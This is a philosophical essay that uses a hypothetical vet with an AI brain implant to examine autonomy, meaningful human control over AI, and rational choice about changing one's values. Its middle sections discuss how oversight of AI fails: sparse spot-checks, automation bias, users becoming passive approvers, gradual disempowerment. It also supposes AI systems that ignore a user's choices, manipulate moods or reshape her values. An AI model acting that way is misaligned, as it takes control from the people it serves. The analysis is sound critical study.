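Ruth can make a drafted reply her own by choosing it, but only if the choice is hers. Philosophers call a person autonomous when she governs herself by her own motives and reasons, but they disagree about what makes motives and reasons her own. This disagreement hardly matters for most decisions, but it matters for Ruth because her implant affects her motives while she is deciding.

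### Ruth resigns

Suppose that before she falls ill, Ruth also teaches two days a week at a veterinary college. The college closes the clinic where her students treat strays for free. She is furious, and spends the weekend deciding whether to stay and fight the closure or leave. Meanwhile, the implant ranks resigning first among her options and dulls her anger. On Monday she resigns, and is pleased with how calmly she did it.

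Some other facts turn out to matter:

- Ruth got the implant partly because she disliked her temper. She wants to be someone who decides calmly.
- She doesn't know that the manufacturer set the ranking to favour whatever would lower her stress soonest. She would be appalled to learn it.
- If the college had offered to reopen the clinic, she would have stayed.
- For thirty years her rule has been never to walk away from a dispute while animals depend on the result.
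- The manufacturer can change the ranking without asking or telling her.

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people are special because they have desires about their desires. An addict may want heroin and also want not to act on that craving. If he takes the drug anyway, he acts on a desire he does not want to act on. On this view, an action is a person's own when she wants to act on the desire behind it. Gerald Dworkin defended a similar view but required "procedural independence", meaning that her endorsement of the desire must not come from manipulation or deception.

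John Christman considers the desire hers if she would not reject it after learning how she came to have it, provided that nothing distorts her thinking when she reflects on it.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998) is about moral responsibility, but philosophers often apply its two main conditions to autonomy. The first is that the mechanism that produces an action must respond to reasons. The person must be able to recognise a sensible range of reasons for acting differently, and she would act on at least one of them in some situation. The second is that the mechanism must be her own, which it becomes when she takes responsibility for the actions it produces.

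Michael Bratman argues that people govern themselves through lasting plans and policies, including policies about which desires to count as reasons. A man who sometimes wants revenge may have a policy of giving that desire no weight. If he acts on the desire in a rage, then on Bratman's view the act isn't fully his.

Relational theorists hold that autonomy depends on other people. According to Marina Oshana, a person is not autonomous if others have the power to decide how she lives, even if she is content with the arrangement. Andrea Westlund's test of autonomy is whether a person is ready to answer for her commitments when others question them.

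| Theory | Is the resignation Ruth's own? | Fact it turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Yes | She wants to act from calm thought and not from temper |
| Dworkin | Doubtful | The damping may have produced her approval |
| Christman | No | She would repudiate the ranking if she knew how the manufacturer had set it |
| Fischer and Ravizza | Probably yes | She would have stayed if the college had reopened the clinic |
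| Bratman | No | Resigning breaks her rule about disputes over animals |
| Oshana | No | The manufacturer can change the ranking without asking her |

If the manufacturer had published its settings and Ruth had not minded, Christman's verdict would change, because it depends on how she came to want to leave. Frankfurt's would stay the same, because he considers only how she regards that desire now.

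Fischer and Ravizza's test is harder to apply than "probably" suggests. Anger can help people notice reasons, and someone who feels none may understand that closing the clinic is unfair without seeing how unfair it is. Ruth could respond to an offer to reopen the clinic and still miss the consideration that mattered most. It is also unclear which mechanism to test. Ruth's own brain responds to reasons well enough, but the ranking would have favoured resigning however many strays depended on the clinic.

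Bratman allows that people can drop old rules for good reasons, so it matters whether Ruth reconsidered her rule or never thought of it. With fighting in second place and no anger to remind her of the rule, she may well not have thought of it.

Oshana's condition works better for a whole life than for a single decision. A prisoner has little say in how he lives, but he can decide for himself to stop speaking to his cellmate. Westlund's condition fits Ruth's case better. When her sister asks why she didn't fight, Ruth might explain her reasons and take her sister's objection seriously, or she might only be able to say that resigning seemed the obvious thing to do.

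### When the device supplies the approval

Frankfurt's theory leads to a regress. If Ruth's desire to leave is hers because she wants to act on it, something must make that second desire hers too. If that is a third desire, it would need a fourth, and so on. Gary Watson pointed out in 1975 that stopping at the second seems arbitrary, because it is still only a desire, even though it is about another desire.

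Frankfurt later replied that the series can stop when the person is satisfied, meaning that she has no inclination to change her attitude. This is reasonable for people who are satisfied because they have thought things through. But Ruth's implant produces the same satisfaction by steadying her moods. If she had felt uneasy about resigning, it would have reduced her unease too.

A case that Alfred Mele published in 1995 makes it hard to believe Frankfurt's view that it doesn't matter how someone came to identify with a desire. Ann is a philosopher who has become devoted to her work over many years. Beth is just as able but cares more about other things. Their dean wants more work out of Beth, so he hires brainwashers who give her Ann's values overnight. The next morning both women endorse their long hours, but only Ann's devotion seems to be her own.

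A device could also interfere with tests that look at a person's history. If someone told Ruth about the ranking while the implant was running, she might start to feel appalled and then feel fine. That is why Christman requires undistorted reflection. Her doctors could switch off the damping before telling her, but as with the sale of the practice, it isn't obvious that Ruth in a black mood is the better judge. A device could also make someone take responsibility for whatever it causes her to do. Fischer and Ravizza exclude such cases by requiring her view of herself to rest on evidence in an appropriate way. Bratman's test is easier to defeat slowly. If, over five years, an implant discouraged Ruth from quarrelling, avoiding quarrels would become her standing policy.

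A defender of Frankfurt can answer that nobody chooses her upbringing either. Perhaps Ruth never walks away from disputes because her mother never did. The best reply is that a child can grow up to question what her mother taught her, whereas some influences give a person nothing to question. Cassinadri (2025), in *The Right to Mental Integrity*, calls an influence "by-passing" if it doesn't engage the person's rational thought. Acting directly on the brain is only a rough sign that an influence is by-passing. If a device delivered a message straight to Ruth's brain, she could still doubt it as she would something she heard. By this standard, the ranking might be acceptable if Ruth could see it and argue with it. The damping is more troubling because it changed how the arguments struck her without giving her a new argument.

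### An implant that only gave warnings

The best-known interviews about an AI implant and autonomy are in *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017). The six patients interviewed were among fifteen Australians with severe epilepsy who received the implant in a trial. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, software learned each patient's patterns, and a hand-held unit warned of a likely seizure so that the patient could take medication or get somewhere safe. The device did not rank options or change moods.

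Four patients said the device gave them more confidence or control, and one ignored it. Only Patient 3 described feeling estranged from herself. She had had seizures since she was sixteen and had pretended for a while that they didn't exist. The device was always beeping and red, which made her feel she had no control over what she would do, and she became depressed again.

Patient 6 had the opposite experience. "It was me, it became me," she said. Her words match those of Rita Leggett, whose story appears in *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*. Leggett received the implant in 2010, at 49, when she was having a seizure about once a week. The device gave her about fifteen minutes' warning, long enough for medication to work, and her seizures stopped while she had it. Hannah Galvin, in the same trial, hated her device and felt as if somebody else were inside her head. It flashed constantly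 because she was having up to a hundred very small seizures a day, far more than she or her doctors had realised, and it predicted them accurately.

The device made Leggett more autonomous because it let her make plans and keep them, and because it left her to decide what to do. She would have gained almost as much if she had thought of it as a smoke alarm rather than as part of herself. Galvin also received accurate information, which should have helped her respond to reasons. It didn't, perhaps because nobody can organise a day around a hundred warnings.

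Feeling more capable can also be misleading. Patient 6 said that nothing could stop her. Gilbert and colleagues regard this as a distorted view of her abilities, and therefore a form of estrangement, even though she welcomed it. They acknowledge that interviews can't show whether patients see themselves accurately. The sample of six is also very small, and the device was remarkably effective for only three of the ten people who completed the trial.

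*Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* argues that an implant could become part of a person's mind because it is close to the brain, may interact continuously with mental processes and can play a significant role in them. Cassinadri objects that the estranged patient's device had all three features and still didn't become part of her self. Cassinadri adds that a device could be part of someone's mind and also manipulate her, in which case protecting the person should take priority over protecting the device. That seems right. A compulsion comes from a person's own brain without being her choice, so even if Ruth's implant is part of her mind, its ranking isn't automatically her judgement.

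### What forced removal takes away

NeuroVista, the company that made the warning device, ran out of money in 2013. It could no longer help if a battery ran down, a lead broke or the implant caused an infection, so surgeons removed Leggett's. Galvin had been relieved to lose hers, but Leggett wept when a journalist asked about her device more than six years later.

In *Expanding the mind and rights of patients with implantable BCIs*, Cassinadri and Ienca (2024) call the removal non-voluntary because refusing it would have exposed Leggett to harm and she had no real alternative. They argue that it wronged her whether or not the device was part of her mind, since she lost either part of herself or something that her abilities to plan and decide depended on. Bratman's theory describes this loss well, because Leggett had built her plans around the warnings. Frankfurt's theory explains less of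 it, because she could still have desires and endorse them.

*Identity Theft, Deep Brain Stimulation, and the Primacy of Post-trial Obligations* (2024) points out that removing an implant may repeat the original loss for people who received it because of an illness or injury. Some writers speak of "forced explantation" even when doctors remove a device for medical reasons. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, a systematic review, objects that this ignores doctors' commitment to avoiding unnecessary harm. The objection is a fair defence of the surgeons, but it does not defend a trial that left them and Leggett with only bad options.

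Some participants agree before surgery to have the device removed when the study ends. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, argue that this consent can be valid when given but still not settle the matter years later, because the person couldn't have known what depending on the device would be like. They would let people leave a study and keep the implant, with continuing support, and would give substantial weight to what a competent user wants now. Their argument is convincing for a device that only shows a warning light, but less so for one like Ruth's, which could weaken any wish to have it removed.

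### Devices as part of a person's relationships

Leggett's independence depended on a company staying in business. Relational theorists would not find this dependence strange in itself, since everyone's independence rests on other people. In 2017, Sara Goering, Eran Klein, Darin Dougherty and Alik Widge extended the idea to neural devices, focusing on brain stimulators that treat psychiatric disorders and adjust themselves automatically, which might leave the patient with no say in the adjustments. They argued that relationships help to make people the agents they are, and that a person's relationship with a device can be one of these. A husband may notice that his wife is becoming depressed before she does, and persuade her to see her friends. If his help supports her agency, a device that detects the same change and responds to it might do so too, but it might also take over, as an overbearing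 husband might.

This account sensibly avoids treating every automatic adjustment as a loss of autonomy. But if a friend had calmed Ruth down that weekend and advised her to resign, she could have asked him why, and discounted his advice if she knew that he hated conflict. She could do neither with the implant. Erler and Müller warn that a company could program an adviser to steer users towards options that suit the company or its business partners. They recommend that advisers always justify their suggestions in detail, which would help Ruth with the ranking. It is harder to justify a change of mood to someone while it is happening, but the implant could at least signal that it was acting.

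### Beliefs that are not one's own

By Monday morning Ruth believed that resigning was her best option. J. Adam Carter argues in *Autonomous Knowledge* (2022) that beliefs, too, can fail to be a person's own, and that such a belief isn't knowledge even if it is true and comes from a reliable source. In Keith Lehrer's example of how this could happen, a surgeon secretly gives Mr Truetemp an implant that produces accurate thoughts about the temperature. Mr Truetemp thinks it is 104 degrees, and it is, but he has no idea why he thinks so. In Carter's view, the problem with such enhancements is that they produce beliefs by bypassing a person's own cognitive abilities.

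Leggett's belief that a seizure was coming passes this test. She saw a red light, knew what it meant and had learned from experience to rely on it. If the device had given her a sudden conviction, that conviction could have been just as accurate, but she would have contributed nothing to the belief. Ruth's ranking is more like the sudden conviction, because it reaches her while she is thinking and she may not be able to tell it from her own weighing of the options.

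The test can't exclude every belief formed without reasoning, or it would exclude most beliefs that come from seeing and hearing. Someone with a cochlear implant who hears the phone ring knows it is ringing. Perhaps the difference is that she has learned when to trust what she hears, so that using the implant has become one of her abilities. Ruth could in principle learn to use the ranking in the same way. But the implant wearer can answer the phone to check whether she was right, while Ruth will never find out what would have happened if she had stayed to fight.

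### What the theories agree on

None of these theories requires Ruth to decide without help. When Leggett's first alert came, she was at the hairdresser, and she went home and got safely into bed. All of the theories could accept that decision as her own, because she wanted to act on the warning, had no reason to repudiate how she had come by it, and could see what it gave her reason to do. They would also agree that a resignation isn't Ruth's if a hijacker sends it through her implant while she is trying to stop it.

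Ruth's actual resignation falls between these cases, and a different implant design could have moved it closer to Leggett's. The implant could have shown its ranking only after she had made her own list, and explained what the ranking favoured. She could have controlled the settings herself and agreed to have the damping switched off until she had decided. If she had then thought about her old rule, concluded that this fight was hopeless and resigned, the decision could count as hers under every theory in the table, even if the implant had also ranked resigning first.

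## Whether human control survives when most of the thinking is artificial

Ruth could make a decision to resign her own by writing a list before she looked at the implant's ranking, but she couldn't do that for a thousand decisions a day. Suppose her adviser and implant now run most of the veterinary practice. They order drugs, set prices, answer clients and book operations, and Ruth spends an hour each evening looking through some of their work. She and the AI form a hybrid agent, a person and a coupled AI considered as one system that decides and acts. Nearly all of its thinking is artificial, whether or not they make up a single mind.

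### Four things control can mean

Control can mean doing most of the computation. By that standard Ruth has lost control of the practice, but a taxi passenger has also lost control of the ride, since the driver does nearly all the looking, predicting and steering. The passenger still sets the aim by deciding where to go, which is another kind of control. She also has a veto if the driver will stop when she tells him to, and she may understand enough to answer for the result. A passenger who offers the driver double the fare to hurry, knowing that his brakes are bad, is responsible for a crash in a way that a passenger asleep in the back is not.

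People can have one of these without the others. A constitutional monarch who signs every bill may have a formal veto but set no aims. A safety inspector may understand exactly why a factory is dangerous but have no power to close it. Doing little of the computation matters mainly because it can weaken the other three, since it is hard for people to veto a decision they never see or answer for one that nobody has explained.

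### Tracking and tracing

The most developed account of what human control requires comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but nobody had said precisely what that was. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out that putting a person in the loop is not enough, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little. They propose two conditions for meaningful control, adapted from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility.

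The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It covers what the system would do in other circumstances, so a good record doesn't prove that a system meets it. In one of their examples, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies by looking for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Ruth's system could make the same kind of mistake. She wants it to treat strays for free, and it might learn to waive the bill for any animal without a microchip. That would work for months, until someone brought in an abandoned dog that had a chip.

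The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understand that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. She need not be thinking about this when the system acts. A drunk driver may be too drunk to control his car, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Pilots normally defer to a collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency, but they may still be to blame if they failed to check beforehand that it would let them do what they ought to do.

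The same person has to have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The weapon is out of control even though everyone means well. Ruth and her implant's manufacturer could easily end up in the same position.

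These conditions suit a hybrid agent, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the mechanism by which a person decides. But they allow a system to track the reasons of a designer or a legislator instead of its user's. This is sensible for a self-driving car, which should follow the traffic laws rather than its owner's private interpretation of them. It is a serious problem for Ruth, though. Her implant may be under meaningful human control, but not under her control, if the manufacturer understands it, accepts responsibility for it and has set it to favour whatever lowers her stress soonest.

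Tracking is also too easy to satisfy when a device can change the reasons it is supposed to track. An adviser that has gradually taught Ruth to care about profit will respond very well to her concern for profit. Showing that she controls it would require comparing its decisions with reasons she had before it influenced her, or formed without its help.

### Whether a small part can govern a large one

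Elon Musk has argued that something much less intelligent than an AI could still direct it, because a similar arrangement already exists in the brain. In a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Elon Musk*), he contrasted the limbic system, the source of impulses such as hunger and anger, with the cortex, which thinks and plans. He said the cortex is far more intelligent but works mostly to satisfy the limbic system, so "the dumb thing controls the smart thing". He hoped that a digital third layer might coexist equally well with the other two. In a 2024 interview on the same podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*), he suggested that humans might be useful to a superintelligent AI as a "source of will".

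Musk's picture of the brain is crude, since the regions involved in emotion and planning are densely connected and neither simply controls the other. But he is right that a small part can govern a large one, as a thermostat governs a furnace. The small part can do this without understanding the large one, as Musk says the limbic system does with the cortex. So the fact that Ruth does only a hundredth of the thinking doesn't show that she has lost control of her aims.

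The comparison gives much less reason to expect that Ruth will keep control. The parts of the brain evolved together. An animal whose cortex ignored its hunger would have left few descendants, and a cortex that ignores hunger today will starve with the rest of the body. Ruth's AI runs on a company's servers and would keep running if she starved.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human labour and thought, so they can't neglect people's needs for long. If AI replaces that labour and thought, the dependence disappears. Deliberate steering also weakens, because people who earn less have less to spend and strikers have less to withhold. Ruth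 used to influence her practice both by giving instructions and by doing thinking it couldn't run without, but now she can only give instructions.

The cortex also changes desires that arise elsewhere in the brain. People learn to like bitter coffee, and talk themselves out of a fear of flying. Musk makes his engineers delete more parts from a design than feels safe, because they remember too vividly the one time they removed something they later needed. He calls this "a cortical override to a limbic instinct". If an AI had the same relationship to Ruth that her cortex has to her limbic system, it would sometimes override her for her own good and gradually change her tastes.

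Musk's favourite example is even more worrying. He remarks on how much thought people put into sex without intending to have children. They satisfy the desire without the reproduction that explains why it evolved. Similarly, an AI whose only task was to keep Ruth content could make her content with the practice without improving it. Her implant already steadies her moods.

Musk doesn't seem confident that the small human part of the thinking will stay in charge. According to The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a video interview from July, he thinks humans will no longer be in control in ten years.

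### Share of computation and share of choice

In the 2024 interview, Musk also argued that people's slow output limits how well AI can serve them. He estimates that a person communicates less than one bit per second, averaged over a day, and thinks implants might raise that a thousandfold or even a millionfold. A faster link would let Ruth express more choices, but whether they had any effect would depend on what the AI did with them.

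Suppose a user picks one of eight targets on a screen, as in the UCLA cursor task, and the AI does all the steering. She picks each target equally often. Let X be the target she picks and Y the one the cursor reaches. The mutual information between them measures how much knowing her choice tells an observer about the outcome:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome, in bits, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows what she picked. If the AI always follows her choice, that choice completely determines the outcome, even though she does none of the steering. No uncertainty remains, so the mutual information is log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

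Now suppose that on half the trials, at random, the AI ignores her and goes to one favourite target. The cursor reaches that target with probability 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/8) = 9/16, and each of the other seven with probability 1/16. So

H(Y) = (9/16) log₂(16/9) + 7 × (1/16) log₂ 16 ≈ 0.467 + 1.75 ≈ 2.217

If she picks the favourite, which happens one time in eight, the outcome is certain. Otherwise it is a coin toss between her target and the favourite, which is worth 1 bit of uncertainty:

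H(Y|X) = 7/8 × 1 = 0.875

The mutual information is therefore about 2.217 − 0.875 = 1.34 bits, less than half of what it was. The division of labour hasn't changed, since she still picks and the AI still steers. The blending rule for a robotic arm has the same limitation, because the AI's share of the command doesn't measure how often the person gets what she wants.

Mutual information is an imperfect measure of control. If the AI always went to the target next to the one Ruth picked, the mutual information would be 3 bits even though she would never get her choice. It would also be 3 bits if the AI chose a target at random and always persuaded her to pick the same one. The measure is symmetrical, so it can't show whether Ruth or the AI is leading. It also doesn't account for how much a choice matters. Whether to sell the practice or keep it is a single bit, but Ruth would rather determine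 that than a thousand bits about appointment times.

### The limits of review

Ruth has a veto over everything the AI does, but she can only use it on a bad decision that she sees and recognises. In her evening hour she checks 20 of the day's 1,000 decisions, or 2 per cent, chosen at random. That gives her three minutes for each. Suppose ten of the thousand are bad, and she recognises half of the bad ones she checks. Her chance of catching any particular bad decision is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, and her chance of catching at least one of the ten is

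1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096

or about 10 per cent. There would have to be 69 bad decisions before she had an even chance of catching one. Checking twice as many half as well wouldn't help, because 0.04 × 0.25 is also 0.01.

Better judgement would help Ruth only to a limited extent, because she would still never check most of the decisions. Erler and Müller distinguish a tool, such as a calculator, which does a task for someone, from an enhancement, which improves the person's own abilities. If an enhancement let Ruth recognise 90 per cent of the bad decisions she checked, her chance of catching at least one would rise to only about 17 per cent.

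She would do better to choose which decisions she checks. If five of the ten bad decisions were among the 20 with the most at stake, and she checked those 20, she would have a 97 per cent chance of catching at least one, even at her old rate of recognition. But somebody has to work out which those 20 are, and if the AI does it, a mistake that made a decision bad might also make it look unimportant.

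These figures assume that Ruth keeps checking conscientiously, but there are reasons to doubt that she would. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, draw on a long line of research on automation bias. When an automated system makes confident recommendations, people tend to accept too many of them and check less for themselves, especially when they are short of time or have a lot on their minds. They may not notice, just as the writers with AI assistants felt in full control of their essays. Nobody knows how carefully someone would check an AI's decisions after ten years in which nearly all of them had been fine.

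A person who approves most of an AI's recommendations hasn't necessarily stopped thinking, because the AI may usually be right. Gutoreva and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Ziyang Guo and others that distinguishes relying on an AI too often or too seldom from relying on it in the wrong cases. Suppose the AI makes 100 recommendations, ten of them bad, and Ruth rejects ten. She has rejected the right number, but if she can't tell good from bad, she will on average reject nine good recommendations and one bad one, and approve the other nine bad ones.

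Ruth may also lose clients if she does more checking. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to be too fast, large-scale and complex for people to oversee closely, and they expect firms that insist on strict oversight to lose business to firms that don't. If the practice across town lets its AI confirm an operation at once, while Ruth's clients have to wait until she has looked at the bookings that evening, some of them will switch to the other practice.

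### Three views of the hybrid agent

On the most optimistic view, Ruth is in control as long as the AI tracks her reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a person can control an outcome without being close to it in space or time. So Ruth might control all thousand decisions without approving any of them, provided that they would change if her reasons changed and that she understands the system well enough to answer for it. This is how a good manager runs a hospital. The view seems right, but it is hard to know whether both conditions hold when Ruth sees so little.

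*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes how a person might gradually lose control to an AI. She lets it handle her schedule, and then draft her emails. Eventually it suggests her goals and manages her professional relationships to achieve them, and she becomes a "passive approver" of plans that the AI started. She delegates only the means at first, so each step looks small, but by the end she has delegated the aims. Leibo and colleagues also imagine people who have to confirm their identity so often, for so many AI agents, that they stop looking at what they are authorising; their approvals would then show only that they were present.

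They connect this with the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues predict for humanity as a whole. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. But Ruth's case doesn't depend on what happens to humanity. Her AI already does the work, so she could become a passive approver even if it never improved.

If she did, it might be unclear who should answer for its mistakes. Leibo and colleagues warn that owners may avoid liability by arguing that they neither controlled nor foresaw what their AI did. They suggest a remedy based on Roman law, under which a master could give a slave a separate fund for doing business and was liable only up to the fund's value. An AI could similarly have to hold registered capital or insurance. This would compensate a client whose dog died after the system ordered the wrong drug, but it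 wouldn't give the client anyone who could explain why it happened, which is part of answering for a mistake.

Gutoreva and colleagues reject the assumption, shared by both views, that the AI is something outside Ruth for her to control. They argue that AI increasingly works inside people's thinking, at a level some psychologists call "System 0", where it filters what people notice and frames their options before they begin to deliberate. Ordinary oversight can't reach that level because the AI is reshaping the mind that is supposed to supervise it. They would therefore treat the AI as part of the self and replace control with "co-regulation", in which person and AI constrain each other. People would still set goals and make value judgements, while the AI would contribute pattern recognition and rapid inference. The AI would also have to justify its suggestions, disclose its uncertainty and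 draw on a range of sources.

They are right that a veto at the end of the process comes too late if the AI has already chosen what Ruth sees. They also acknowledge that nobody has directly tested their framework and that System 0 is still a theoretical proposal. But making the AI part of Ruth doesn't remove the question of control, since a compulsion is also part of a person and we can still ask whether she controls it. If people still set the goals, co-regulation preserves human control in one of its most important senses. It abandons control only if the AI may also regulate Ruth's goals, and then it is hard to see what would stop her from passively approving the AI's choices while being called a co-regulator.

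### Telling them apart

All three views could fit an evening in which Ruth looks through 20 decisions and approves them all, but they predict different results if somebody interferes.

| Test | The AI tracks her reasons | She is a passive approver | They regulate each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth visits a supplier, dislikes how it treats its animals and says so once | Orders change without her checking each one | Orders continue unless she catches them | The AI asks how much more she is willing to pay, then orders change |
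| Someone plants a harmless but plainly bad recommendation | She may miss it, but such errors are rare | She approves it | She usually questions it |
| She decides some cases before seeing the AI's answer | The answers mostly agree | She has no answer, or drops it when she sees the AI's | The answers sometimes differ, and each side corrects the other |
| They disagree repeatedly about what matters | The AI gives way | She gives way | Either may give way, for a reason she can state |

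The supplier test is the most informative because Ruth's new reason can't have come from the AI. Agreement in the third test is harder to interpret, since it could mean that the AI has learned to follow Ruth or that Ruth has learned to follow the AI. Gutoreva and colleagues suggest two ways to measure how closely a person and an AI are coupled: the mutual information between their decisions over time, and how far the person's conclusions differ from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions. Mutual information would be high whether Ruth or the AI was leading, which is the same problem that appeared in the example of the eight targets. The second measure is more useful, particularly if the comparison includes some decisions Ruth makes with the AI switched off.

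The results may differ between parts of her work. The drug orders might change the day after she complained about the supplier, while the prices stayed where the AI had set them, because she hadn't thought about prices for years and had no reasons for the AI to track. She could then leave the drug orders alone and spend her next few evenings working out what she thinks a poor client should pay.

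## Whether one can rationally agree to a change in one's own values

When Ruth, a vet, decides what a poor client should pay, she can start from what she already cares about. That is harder when the decision will change what she cares about. Suppose a clinic offers her an upgrade that would let her keep thousands of patients in mind at once. The clinic expects it to make her much more interested in disease across whole animal populations and less moved by the stray in front of her. Ruth finds this prospect rather cold, though the upgraded woman would probably be happy with it. Nobody has had the upgrade yet, so nobody can tell her what it is like. Philosophers call this a transformative choice because she can't imagine the outcome beforehand and it would change the preferences she would use to judge it.

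### A sum with missing numbers

According to the standard theory of rational choice, a person should choose the act with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o|a) × U(o)

To calculate an action's expected utility, a person multiplies the probability that it leads to each possible outcome by that outcome's utility, which is how much she values it, and adds up the results. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2015) argues that people can't assign these utilities for some of the biggest decisions of their lives.

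Paul's main example is having a first child. She compares a prospective parent to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson, who has learned everything science can teach about colour but has lived only in a black-and-white room. Until she leaves, Mary doesn't know what red looks like, whether seeing it will delight or terrify her, or how strongly. Similarly, someone who decides to have a child because of what she thinks it will be like has made up the value her decision depends on, and so has someone who decides against it for that reason. Either may guess right, but Paul doesn't think a lucky guess makes the choice rational.

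Some rules for choosing work even when the probabilities are unknown. For example, a cautious person can pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but she still has to know how bad each outcome would be. She can use this rule in an unfamiliar restaurant because she has eaten bad fish before, but she can't use it to decide whether to try Vegemite if she has never tasted anything like it.

Paul's *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, raises the second difficulty. Suppose all your friends have become vampires, and they tell you that they love it and would never go back. They now have vampire preferences, which you don't share. So even if Ruth could find out exactly how much the upgraded woman would enjoy her life, she would still have to decide whether that woman's opinion should count.

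Paul's conclusion applies only to people who choose based on what an outcome would be like for them, and Ruth might have other reasons. If her disease would soon kill her without an operation, she may know enough about that outcome to accept almost any other. The distinction between therapy and enhancement didn't help much with identity, but it does help here, because the upgrade would replace a life that Ruth already finds good.

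### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own solution is for people facing a transformative choice to ask whether they want to discover who they will become. Similarly, someone who has never eaten durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, can't compare its taste with that of pineapple, but she can decide whether she wants to discover what it tastes like.

This works well for choosing breakfast, but Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that it doesn't supply the missing number for bigger decisions. It tells people to ignore everything except the value of a new experience, which is no better justified than ignoring everything except beauty. *Choosing to be changed* adds that it neglects moral reasons and practical identity, the roles and commitments a person lives by. Ruth may be very curious about the upgrade, but the owners of sick animals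 also have an interest in whether she goes on caring about them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher Agnes Callard points out that the proposal gives no way to value one discovery above another, so it couldn't help Ruth choose between two upgrades that would each reveal something. Curiosity gives Ruth a reason to consider the upgrade, but only a weak reason to have it.

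### Evidence from other people

Another reply is that Ruth doesn't need to know what the upgrade is like, only how much she would value it. Pettigrew suggests treating that value as one more uncertain fact. In his invented example, 30 per cent of parents value being a parent at −12, 60 per cent at 3 and 10 per cent at 10. Someone with no reason to think she is unusual can then calculate:

(0.3 × −12) + (0.6 × 3) + (0.1 × 10) = −0.8

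She compares the result with the value of remaining childless, without ever having imagined parenthood correctly. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) also argues that people can choose rationally by relying on what others say about the value of an experience.

Paul imagines Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy, deciding not to have one simply because of the statistics, and finds this way of choosing bizarre. Pettigrew answers that Sally can use the statistics as evidence about herself without letting other people's values replace hers. That seems right, because if most people with Sally's temperament were miserable as parents, it would be odd for her to ignore that.

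But the evidence has to be about people like her. The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that although about 0.7 per cent of living people will die in the next year, that isn't necessarily the chance that a particular 35-year-old man will. Moss concludes that such figures often don't give people the knowledge they need to make a serious decision. Pettigrew thinks requiring knowledge is too strict, but he agrees that probabilities taken directly from sparse statistics aren't justified.

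Nobody has had the upgrade Ruth is considering, so there are no statistics on its effects, even from people unlike her. Studies of deep brain stimulation help little, because those patients were regaining old abilities. Ruth could still guess the probabilities, but small errors would matter. If Pettigrew's worst group were 20 per cent of parents instead of 30, and his best group 20 per cent instead of 10, the answer would rise from −0.8 to 1.4. Surveys could narrow that range for parents, but Ruth has no way yet to narrow hers.

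Paul allows that a perfect physical duplicate could have the experience first and report its value, but dismisses this as science fiction. A clinic capable of scan-and-copy uploading might do something similar. Ruth's copy would be an excellent source, but by the time she reported back, her values would already have changed, like those of Paul's vampires. The copy would also have been the first patient, with the same reasons as Ruth to hesitate.

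### Averaging present and future values

Pettigrew's answer to the second difficulty is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves who may value different things. She uses her present beliefs to estimate what will happen, but averages the selves' utilities. If we leave out the past selves, the value of an outcome is

U(o) = w × U_present(o) + (1 − w) × U_future(o)

where w is the weight she gives to her present values.

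Suppose staying as she is scores 10 for Ruth, both now and later, since her values wouldn't change. The upgrade scores 4 by her present values and 18 by those she would come to have. Its overall score is

4w + 18(1 − w) = 18 − 14w

This is more than 10 if w is less than 4/7, or about 0.57. With equal weights, the upgrade scores 11, so Ruth should have it.

The calculation so far assumes that the upgraded woman would be Ruth. Suppose the probability of that is only p, and Ruth assigns a value of 0 to the outcome in which the upgraded woman is someone else. With equal weights, the upgrade is then worth 11p, so it is worth choosing only if p is more than 10/11 (about 0.91). Philosophers disagree so much about survival that it would be hard for anyone to be that confident of surviving a radical upgrade.

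| Weight on present values | Upgrade's score if Ruth survives | Chance of survival needed to prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14.5 | more than 69% |
| 0.5 | 11 | more than 91% |
| 4/7 | 10 | never preferred; a tie at 100% |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | never preferred |

The value of zero is also open to question. If Ruth agrees with Parfit that a successor can preserve much of what matters, she might give that outcome a value of 5 instead. With equal weights, p would then only need to exceed about 0.83.

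### Who sets the weights

A weight of 1 would rule out any change that Ruth now dislikes, however much she would come to value it, while a weight of 0 would justify any operation that left patients happy enough with it. Pettigrew thinks rationality leaves people largely free to choose a weight between these extremes, but he suggests giving more weight to selves who share more of one's memories, experiences and values.

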